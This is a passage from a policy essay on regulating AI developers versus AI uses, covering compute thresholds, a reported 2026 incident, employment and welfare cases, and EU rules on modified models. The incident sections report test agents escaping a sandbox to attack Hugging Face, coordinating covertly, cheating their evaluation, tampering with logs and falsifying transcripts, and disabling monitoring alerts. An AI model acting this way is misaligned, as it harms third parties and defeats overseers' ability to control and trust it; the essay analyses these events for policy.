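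The new formula counts only high-precision arithmetic, because including lower-precision arithmetic had overstated some computers' scientific power by up to a factor of two. This suited weapons simulations, but AI developers now train models largely with lower-precision arithmetic, so the measure is a poor guide to a machine's value for AI. When the government restricted AI chips in October 2022, it set separate performance thresholds for them.

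The limit for whole computers rose again in 2011, 2012 and 2014, and in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). The Bureau raised it from 29 to 70 in *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) because ordinary business servers were approaching the old limit. It expected the new one to last "a few years".

### What this means for compute thresholds

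The history of the export limits is good evidence for a16z's warning that a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. It is weaker evidence against thresholds that a regulator can update, since the United States has kept this one in use for three decades. The more serious problem is that officials raised the limit when computers became widely available, without establishing that the uses they had feared were no longer dangerous. A regulator that raises a compute threshold whenever more developers reach it would make the same mistake.

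Mistakes in regulating AI would have different consequences, however. An outdated export limit could make a manufacturer lose a sale to a foreign competitor, whereas an outdated threshold in a disclosure law requires a developer to publish a document. Export officials also had to trace buyers in uncooperative countries, while a state can demand records from its own developers. But a model can improve through fine-tuning or longer reasoning, while a computer's speed is fairly stable after sale.

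Clustering has close equivalents in AI, such as dividing a task among many small models. It also remains a problem for hardware controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that current controls on AI chips cannot by themselves stop buyers from pooling weaker chips or renting computing power online.

The government has since extended export controls from chips to models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a January 2025 rule, later rescinded, that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models instead applied to two products by name, Mythos and Fable. Naming a model avoids arguments about how to measure it, but a developer cannot know in advance whether officials will choose its model.

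### Why some makers have duties and others do not

Governments seem most willing to regulate makers when they can detect a product's dangers before sale. A laboratory can measure a computer's radio emissions, and a clinical trial can reveal a drug's side effects, but no test of a hammer shows who will misuse it. AI poses both kinds of danger. A developer can test whether a model finds software flaws, but cannot see how an employer will set its cut-off. Makers may also hide dangers they know about. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that oil and tobacco companies misrepresented critical data while policymakers were deciding what to do. The report does not attribute the same motives to AI companies, but such cases support disclosure duties even where no regulator could set a safety standard.

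Relying on a single check by the maker makes less sense when a product can change after it is sold. The FCC could pass responsibility to whoever modified a computer because the agency could test the altered machine. An AI developer may itself change a hosted model every few weeks.

The choice also depends on whether the authorities can find and deter users. Drivers have licences and number plates, and most employers have a registered address, so rules on use can work for both. A foreign weapons laboratory that hides its purchases and an anonymous fraudster with a downloaded model are much harder to reach. But untraceable users are not always a reason to regulate the maker. Sony's customers copied programmes in private, and the Court still did not hold Sony liable, partly because it found that recording programmes to watch later was unlikely to do the studios much harm.

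The severity of the worst case can outweigh all of this. The United States controlled fast computers despite their many civilian uses because a few buyers might design nuclear weapons with them. But even for the worst weapons, governments mostly acted after someone had used them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that the treaty banning the use of chemical weapons came ten years after the large-scale attacks of 1915, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came 23 years after the first nuclear attack. It conjectures that governments will have less time between credible evidence of dangerous AI capabilities and the deployment of those capabilities. These precedents cannot confirm this, but if it is right, legislators will have to decide on duties for developers before they can learn from a disaster.

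## Risks that rules on use cannot reach

A rule on uses takes effect in stages. Someone puts an AI system to a use, the law classifies that use, the deployer complies, and the authorities find and punish deployers who don't. The rule does not reach some risks because one of these stages never happens. In July 2026, for example, AI agents broke into another company's servers while their developer was still testing them. No customer had deployed them, so a rule for deployers would not have applied to anyone.

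### The July 2026 break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model it did not intend to release, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Researchers had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking in OpenAI's products, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

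OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate at the company for a total of six days. Two work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They reported their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted roughly two and a half days.

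Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own five days later. The agents had accessed five customer datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI says the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe. The internal test that led to the breach did not have those guardrails.

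### Which AI laws applied

The use-based laws barely covered this. Colorado's new act concerns decisions about jobs, loans and similar opportunities, and a violation of Texas's law requires harmful intent. The EU's high-risk duties have not taken effect, and its list of sensitive uses does not include a developer's security tests.

Laws on developers did only slightly better. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (not yet in force) and Illinois's SB 315 define a reportable "critical safety incident" the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, at least a bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

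Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They weren't sure that the agents had deceived anyone. The later finding about tampering with logs makes deception easier to establish, but the condition about catastrophic risk is still hard to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. They also object that officials would often need the details of an incident to decide whether the developer has to report it, when the purpose of a report is to provide those details.

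SB 53 requires reports only about models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and public information does not show whether the internal model had crossed that threshold, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, but the institute doubts that the AI Act clearly required it to. Legislators wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems and never adapted it to models. The definition covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's non-binding guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches. The Act also generally applies only to models on the EU market. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, while the incident was under way, but never released the other model, which was internal. If the agents had used only the internal model,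 OpenAI might have had no duty to report. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of shared code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

A company-level rule could close most of these gaps. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that California require frontier developers to report escapes and autonomous cyberattacks by any of their models, including those still in training, whether or not they cause harm. The FRONTIER Act would also cover loss of control even if no one has been injured. But OpenAI learned of the attack too late for a report to have stopped it, so the institute's proposed duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents is at least as important as reporting.

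SB 53 addresses internal use directly. According to the California Legislature, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The word "any" weakens this duty because developers can reduce what they have to report by doing fewer assessments.

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. This is plausible if the internal model met the bill's compute and cost conditions. The bill required developers to assess a model before using it internally and to take reasonable care. However, the damage was far below $500 million, so the state would have had to argue about what might have happened. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but after the break-in it publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web reports in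 *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisances, but not SB 53.

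The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a community shares. The state argues that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

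SB 53 could still matter, because a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute to show that a business practice is unlawful. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published safety frameworks, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, OpenAI may have violated SB 53 even if it had no duty to report the attack. Politico may therefore have been too categorical in reporting, as relayed by The Next Web, that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules.

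The choice of law affects the penalties. Under SB 53, a developer that violates its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties for the two defendants would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count differently, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and is seeking court orders that would change how the company works.

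OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. If the problem is that widespread, though, a law covering all the laboratories makes more sense than a suit against one.

### When the developer is also the user

Supporters of regulating uses can reply that OpenAI was a deployer as well as a developer, because it ran the agents, gave them a task and chose the safeguards. Cameron, in *The five-day gap*, argues for governing the whole system through which a model can act. A legislature could apply this idea by requiring anyone who runs a hacking agent to isolate and monitor it. That rule would have covered OpenAI and would also cover a security firm running the same agent.

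A rule that covers testing would be good, but it abandons the distinction in Perault's title, *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, because testing a model is part of developing it. If running an agent in a test counts as use, so does letting it practise tasks during training, and a rule on uses then governs much of what a developer does.

The other reply is that existing law already covers the developer. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company reported the attack to law enforcement. But computer-crime statutes usually require that someone knowingly or intentionally gained access without permission, and nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to do so. Hugging Face could sue for negligence if it could show that OpenAI was careless, but courts often restrict claims for purely financial losses. California's suit avoids some of these difficulties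 because it concerns OpenAI's business practices and the danger to the public, and does not depend on how much Hugging Face lost.

The suit therefore supports the claim that existing law can deal with AI, but it is a difficult precedent for people who want the law to leave development alone, because a judge may have to decide how securely a developer should isolate its models. OpenAI would then learn what the law required only after the incident. Opponents of SB 1047 objected to its duty of reasonable care for the same reason.

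California sued four months after the break-in. That delay is tolerable when the harm is access to five datasets, but would be much less tolerable if agents had shut down a hospital. A court order might prevent the next incident at OpenAI but not one at another developer, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. The state also had trouble finding out what had happened. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages, and had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents.

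This incident better supports Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience, since the victim's own defences ended the attack after the developer's monitoring had failed. Bonta objects that the public should not have to pay for protection against AI companies' unsafe experiments. Both points are fair, and many organisations with an internet connection lack engineers like Hugging Face's to defend them.

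### Theft of models and research secrets

Someone who steals a model's weights may not use them for months, and until then there is no use to regulate. A rule on deployment puts no duty on the company that failed to guard the weights. It applies to the thief once the thief runs the model, but a thief such as a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to comply.

A rule on developers can require them to protect models from theft, as the EU does for models with systemic risk. It can also require them to report thefts promptly, but SB 53 does this badly. Developers must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their removal, only if it results in death or bodily injury. California might not learn of a theft until the stolen model had hurt someone, and then only if the developer could trace the injury to the theft. The Institute for Law & AI would require developers to report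 the theft of unreleased weights immediately. The European Commission's guidelines already treat copying a model's parameters out of a secure environment as a serious breach, including when the model does the copying.

Research secrets are not part of a model's weights, so only a company-wide duty of the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would protect them. Even that duty would probably not stop a determined state from stealing them, but it could make the theft slower and more expensive, and help the government learn that a rival may soon have the same technology.

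### Agents without a set purpose

Laws that list sensitive uses classify a system by its purpose. OpenAI's purpose in July was to find out how dangerous its models were, which regulators want developers to do. The agents had a hacking task, but nobody told them to attack a real company.

Other incidents are equally hard to fit into a list of high-risk uses. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups filed against five AI developers, alleges that agents acting without human control tried to hack a university's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to see Georgia's vote count data. These are an opponent's allegations, but a legislator drafting such a list would be unlikely to think of all three. A general prohibition, such as the one on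 hacking, needs no list because it applies whatever the agent's purpose, but it does not specify what precautions to take.

A compute threshold also avoids the problem, because it does not depend on what the model is for. The law can then require the developer to test whether its models break rules while pursuing a goal. But a customer who runs the agent decides which accounts and files it can open, and testing the model alone cannot cover every combination. The July agents might have done no harm if they had run behind the guardrails of OpenAI's own products.

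The law could fill this gap by regulating access. Anyone who let an agent run code and reach the internet would have to limit its permissions and keep a record of its actions. This would be a rule on use, but it would apply based on what the agent can do rather than its purpose. It would cover many ordinary businesses, so the duties would have to be light.

### Flaws that a deployer cannot detect

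A deployer can also meet every legal requirement and still miss the danger. Suppose a flaw from training makes the recruitment tool's model reject a qualified applicant for no reason in one of every 100,000 applications. An employer that tests the tool on 1,000 CVs has about a 1% chance of seeing the error. If 10,000 employers run the same test, about 100 of them will see one odd result, and each will probably ignore it. A developer that ran all 10 million tests would see about 100 failures and could look for a common cause.

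More testing helps less if a model can cheat on the tests. The July agents cheated on the test meant to measure them, and some falsified their own transcripts. METR had reported a few months earlier that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. One model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. According to the complaint against OpenAI, the company reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

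Duties on developers are more useful here because the developer has the training data and can change the model. They may still fail, since no law can make a company find a flaw that nobody knows how to detect. A law that accepted a good test score as proof of safety could make matters worse. Outside investigators can help, but Wijk and colleagues could work at OpenAI only because the company let them in. The Institute for Law & AI wants California's emergency services office to have the power to compel records and testimony, and to examine the systems involved with outside experts.

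### Users who cannot be found or cannot pay

Punishment deters people who expect to be caught and have something to lose. If a hypothetical user with $50,000 in savings has a 10% chance of being caught for an attack, the expected financial loss is at most $5,000, whether the attack causes $100,000 of damage or $100 million. In the second case, the victims could recover at most 0.05% of their losses even if the police found the attacker. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but it also depends on an arrest.

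Autonomous agents make attackers harder to identify. Hugging Face could tell that agents had attacked it but not who was running them. It found out because OpenAI came forward, which an anonymous criminal would not do.

A rule on developers lets the authorities act against a company they can locate and fine. It is much less effective if the developer is in a country that will not cooperate, or once users can download the model, because the developer can then no longer cut off misuse by closing accounts.

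Even a rich developer may be unable to pay for the worst outcomes. The Irreplaceable Education Fund cites a November 2026 filing with US securities regulators in which Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Companies write such warnings broadly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so this is not an estimate of likely damage. But if the harm were too great for either the user or the developer to compensate the victims, the threat of paying damages would give both too little reason to be careful, so the law has to require precautions in advance.

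## Harms that rules on models cannot reach

A law can require precautions only from companies that can take them, and model developers cannot prevent every harm. Even if a developer tests its models, guards their weights and files every required report, the police can still arrest the wrong person, an employer can reject qualified applicants, a welfare agency can bill people for debts they do not owe, and a stranger can turn a holiday photograph into pornography. Such harms have four main sources: systems too small to meet any threshold in rules on models, sound tools used in the wrong setting, organisations that do not correct their mistakes, and misuse of abilities that other people need for lawful work.

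### Systems too small for any threshold

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams outside his home on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had matched his old driving licence photograph to blurry security footage of someone else. He spent about 30 hours in custody. In a 2024 settlement, the city's police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face recognition result alone.

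Rules on general-purpose AI models do not cover software that only compares faces, and they are even further from covering a simple fraud score. Fitting a score with 100 inputs to a million past cases, in 100 passes over the data, takes fewer than 10^11 operations, less than a trillionth of the 10^23 at which the EU's duties for general-purpose models usually begin. Yet the Dutch tax authority used a score to choose which childcare benefit claims to check, and for years one of its inputs was whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory in 2020.

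A threshold low enough to include such a score would also cover almost every statistical program. A legislature can instead give duties to the maker of a narrow system based on the system's purpose, as the EU does with its high-risk list. Bias testing by the maker would be useful. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many face recognition algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some ethnic groups as for others, while some algorithms did much better. A vendor could run the same test before selling its software.

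Even a good test result would not make a facial recognition match safe to rely on. If software wrongly matches one face in 100,000 and the police search a database of 10 million photographs for a thief, they can expect about 100 false matches. If the thief's photograph is not in the database, every match is false. The vendor can display a warning about this, but only a rule for the police can require a detective to look for other evidence before an arrest.

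### A sound tool in the wrong setting

A tool can also do its own task well and fail at the task its users give it. Wang and colleagues note that predictive systems are very sensitive to the exact task they were trained for. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) documented a program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future medical costs, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Selecting patients by their health instead would have raised the Black share of those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

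After the researchers compared the program's scores with patients' actual health, the maker reduced this bias by changing what the program predicted. If a rule had required the maker to test the program only against its stated target, cost, those tests would have shown little wrong.

An employer can produce a similar failure by changing one setting. Suppose a software firm tests its recruitment tool on 1,000 qualified applicants who have taken a career break and 1,000 who have not. At a cut-off of 50 points, the tool rejects 10% of each group. It also accepts the same share of unqualified applicants from each group, so its error rates are the same for both groups.

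| Score of qualified applicants | No career break | Career break |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 to 69 | 150 | 450 |
| 70 or more | 750 | 450 |
| **Rejected at a cut-off of 50** | **10%** | **10%** |
| **Rejected at a cut-off of 70** | **25%** | **55%** |

Many people with a career break score just above 50, perhaps because the tool has less recent experience to assess. An employer with too many applicants then raises the cut-off to 70. The model has not changed, but the employer now rejects more than half of the qualified people who took a break and a quarter of the other qualified applicants.

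A different pool of applicants can have a similar effect even if the cut-off stays at 50. Suppose the firm's test included 1,000 people with a career break, of whom 900 had taken a short one and 100 a long one. The tool rejected 45 of those with a short break (5%) and 55 of those with a long one (55%). Another employer advertises to people returning to work after many years, so 600 of its 1,000 qualified applicants with a break have taken a long one. At the same rates, the tool rejects 350 of the 1,000 (35%), compared with 10% of those without a break.

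The law could require the software firm to publish error rates at several cut-offs and for both short and long breaks. The firm could also build a warning into the control that moves the cut-off. But the firm cannot test the tool on people who have not yet applied. The employer will have trouble testing the tool too, because it rarely learns which rejected applicants were qualified. It can still compare how often the tool rejects each group, if it knows which group each applicant belongs to.

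Some of that information is legally sensitive. The European Union acknowledges in the recitals to the Digital Omnibus that deployers, as well as providers, can cause bias. The regulation therefore lets deployers process protected data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it does not require them to look for it.

### Mobley v. Workday

If a vendor's tool and an employer's settings together produce a discriminatory result, a court has to decide who is liable. The leading American case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform of Workday, a human resources software company, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers,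 alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday replied that federal employment discrimination law does not cover it because it only supplies software.

In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the central claims to proceed. The law also covers an employer's "agent", and Lin held that Workday would be an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had handed it their traditional job of rejecting applicants or advancing them. She contrasted this with an employer who might use a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because its product takes no part in the decision.

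Lin also put a hypothetical case to Workday's lawyer in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers don't know that it does. If the law did not cover agents, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had meant to discriminate, for lack of supporting facts, but allowed the disparate impact claim, which does not require intent, to proceed.

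This test depends on the role the software plays in hiring, so the compute used to train it is irrelevant. It probably would not cover a developer whose general-purpose model underlies the vendor's tool, since the employer has delegated nothing to that developer. The case is harder when a recruiter asks a chatbot for a shortlist. The chatbot does rank the applicants, but its maker may have forbidden this use, in which case it would be odd to call the maker the employer's agent.

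In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin let the plaintiffs invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. The order treats the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants as a single policy, however much weight each employer gave the results. At that stage the plaintiffs needed little more than plausible allegations. The group could be very large. Workday said employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

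In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed, even for applicants and jobs outside the state. She also refused to dismiss a claim that the software penalises signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment history, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. That claim resembles the career-break problem in the recruitment example.

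The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. It argues that two companies built the three features, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.

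Workday's point about configuration is a strong argument against a single trial for everybody, but it does not show that the software played no part in the harm. In the cut-off example, every employer uses the same tool with the same uneven scores, and the harm is much greater at the employers that raise the cut-off. Evidence about only the tool or only the settings would not show this.

Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. A legal duty to test and keep the results would give courts evidence beyond the company's word, but such tests would not show how hundreds of employers used the scores. The data needed to check for harm may also be missing. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over contains no ages.

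The age claim could also fail for a reason unrelated to the software. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts outside California have held. If a higher court agreed, better testing or evidence would not save the claim.

### Organisations that do not correct their mistakes

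Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to find welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. Their income for the year would be A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would assume that they had hidden A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight on benefits. They would then have to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before.

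The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the averaging had no legal basis. Officials had stopped contacting employers and making other checks that used to catch errors. When people appealed, a tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, but the department did not challenge those rulings in court or change the scheme.

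The case involved almost no advanced AI. Dividing by 26 needs no trained model, so a rule on models would have had nothing to apply to. Many rules on AI uses would not have covered it either. The EU's AI Act lists decisions about public benefits as high-risk, but it does not count software as AI if it only follows rules written by people. The case is therefore better evidence for laws on all automated decisions than for either side of the AI dispute. The Royal Commission recommended that people affected by such decisions have a clear way to seek review, and that agencies open their rules and algorithms to independent experts.

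If the government had bought an AI model for the job, a rule on models could have required the supplier to test it on people with irregular work and report how often it produced false debts. This would have given officials another warning, but they continued for years despite the one they already had from their own lawyers.

### Abilities that lawful users need

In the first days of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in ordinary photographs or put them in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X first limited the feature to paying users, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The European Commission opened an investigation under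 the EU's law on online platforms.

The AI Act's list of banned practices did not cover systems that generate such images. The Commission's annual review identified this as a potential gap, according to *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual*, a notice on a Portuguese government website. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 to the Omnibus's ban, which took effect on 2 December.

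Laws on catastrophic risk, such as SB 53, were never meant to address intimate images made without consent. Removing every model's ability to make such images would stop the harm, but would also stop lawful work. The European Union says in the Omnibus that its ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability, and gives virtual clothes fitting and mammograms as examples of acceptable applications. Narayanan and Kapoor came to accept that a model cannot determine whether the person in a picture has consented.

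The ban therefore regulates what providers do much more than it regulates models themselves. It requires reasonable safeguards, and the recitals suggest examples such as removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. A provider whose system is meant to make intimate images lawfully should have a reliable way to collect proof of consent. In April, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) had asked for a ban limited to systems without adequate safeguards and warned of side effects on open-source AI. The final text follows much of this advice, and the corrections expected of a provider depend partly on how it releases its system.

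Even good filters make mistakes. Suppose a service receives 100,000 forbidden requests and 10 million lawful ones in a month. A filter that stops 99% of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones will let 1,000 forbidden images through and refuse 100,000 lawful requests. A stricter filter would let fewer forbidden images through but refuse more lawful requests.

The ban also leaves out some of what happened in January. For adults, it covers realistic images that expose intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity, so it would not cover many of the bikini pictures, however humiliating they were for the women. And the Act does not count a private individual acting for personal reasons as a deployer, so a teenager who makes fake nudes of a classmate at home would be liable only under other laws, if at all. Once the image exists, no safeguard in the model can help the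 classmate, who needs a platform to take it down and perhaps the police to find out who made it.

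## Modified models and open-weight models

People who modify a model can remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. Companies routinely modify models they did not make, and anyone can modify a model whose weights are public. A law that regulates developers therefore has to determine who is responsible for a modified model and what a developer must do before making a model's weights public.

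### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act does not settle who must comply when one company modifies another's general-purpose model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission (2025) proposed an answer in its guidelines that July. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. (Changes to high-risk systems, such as the recruitment tool, have their own test of substantial modification.)

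Modifiers who cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute, and cannot estimate it, use a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if that model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. These thresholds are only fallbacks, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) presents them as though they applied to every modification.

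Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and another company fine-tunes it. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. If compute follows the same proportion, the figures are:

| | FLOP | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| One-third limit | 2 × 10^25 | 33% |
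| Fallback, if the original figure is unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning at 1% | 6 × 10^23 | 1% |

The company would have to use 33 times as much compute to reach the limit, and more than five times as much to reach the fallback. A rarer, larger modification of 5 × 10^24 FLOP falls between the two. The company making it becomes a provider only if it does not know the original model's training compute. A developer that keeps this figure secret can therefore leave its customers with extra duties.

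The Commission chose a relative limit because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so it cancels out:

new compute ÷ original compute ≈ new examples ÷ original examples

If the developer trained its model on 15 trillion words, a modifier would reach the limit after training it on about 5 trillion more. The rule treats large and small models alike, as the Commission intended, but it mostly measures how much data the modifier added, regardless of what the model learned from it.

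An earlier draft would have covered far more companies. It set a fixed limit of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The 1% fine-tune in the table uses 200 times that much compute.

### What a modifier has to do

If the original model has no systemic risk, a modifier that becomes a provider need only document the change, summarise the data it added and apply a copyright policy to that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, test the modified model and reduce its systemic risks. The Commission expects few companies to reach the limit at present, but thinks the number may grow as modifications use more compute.

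Even the light duties can be awkward to meet, because a company that now modifies a model already on the market before August 2025 may have to document its changes before the developer has documented the model. The developer has until August 2027 to comply, according to *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), a guide by compliance professionals.

The rule also depends on who makes the change. The Commission treats everything the original developer does after the main training run starts as part of the same model, so the developer never becomes the provider of a new model by fine-tuning its own. When a customer supplies the data and the fine-tuning runs on the developer's servers, it can be unclear who is making the change. The Commission would consider who controls the weights.

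The rule applies to each modifier separately, so changes can add up without anyone reaching the limit. If one company modifies a model using 30% of the original compute and a second company then uses another 30%, both stay under the one-third limit, even though together they have used 60%.

A modification can also take a model over the systemic-risk threshold unnoticed. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning compute probably counts towards the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the second company is not a provider because it used only 22% of the original compute. The developer's own model is still below the threshold. Apparently neither company would have to notify the Commission, which could designate the modified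 model only if it found out about it.

### Cheap changes with large effects

The main weakness of a compute limit is that dangerous changes to a model can take little compute. Williams and colleagues report research showing that people can undo a model's safety training at relatively low cost while keeping most of its abilities. Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens safeguards, so a company like the software firm in the recruitment example might weaken them by accident without noticing.

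Cheap changes can improve a model's abilities too. Williams and colleagues cite a study of techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools. Most of the techniques improved results on the chosen benchmarks more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP would perform on those tests like one trained with 3 × 10^26. The gains may not carry over to other tasks, and Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of modifications causing harm. They suggest this may be because harms are hard to trace to particular changes.

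The guidelines treat compute only as an indication of whether a company that modifies a model becomes a provider. A company that used little compute to remove a model's safeguards might still become one because it had significantly changed the systemic risk. Endal and colleagues consider it an open question whether such low-compute changes bring new duties. One firm they describe built chatbots on GPT-4 by writing prompts and connecting company documents. It concluded that it was not a model provider but kept technical documentation anyway. A careful business can take that precaution, but someone who removes safeguards in order to misuse a model is unlikely to send the Commission any documents, wherever the compute threshold is set.

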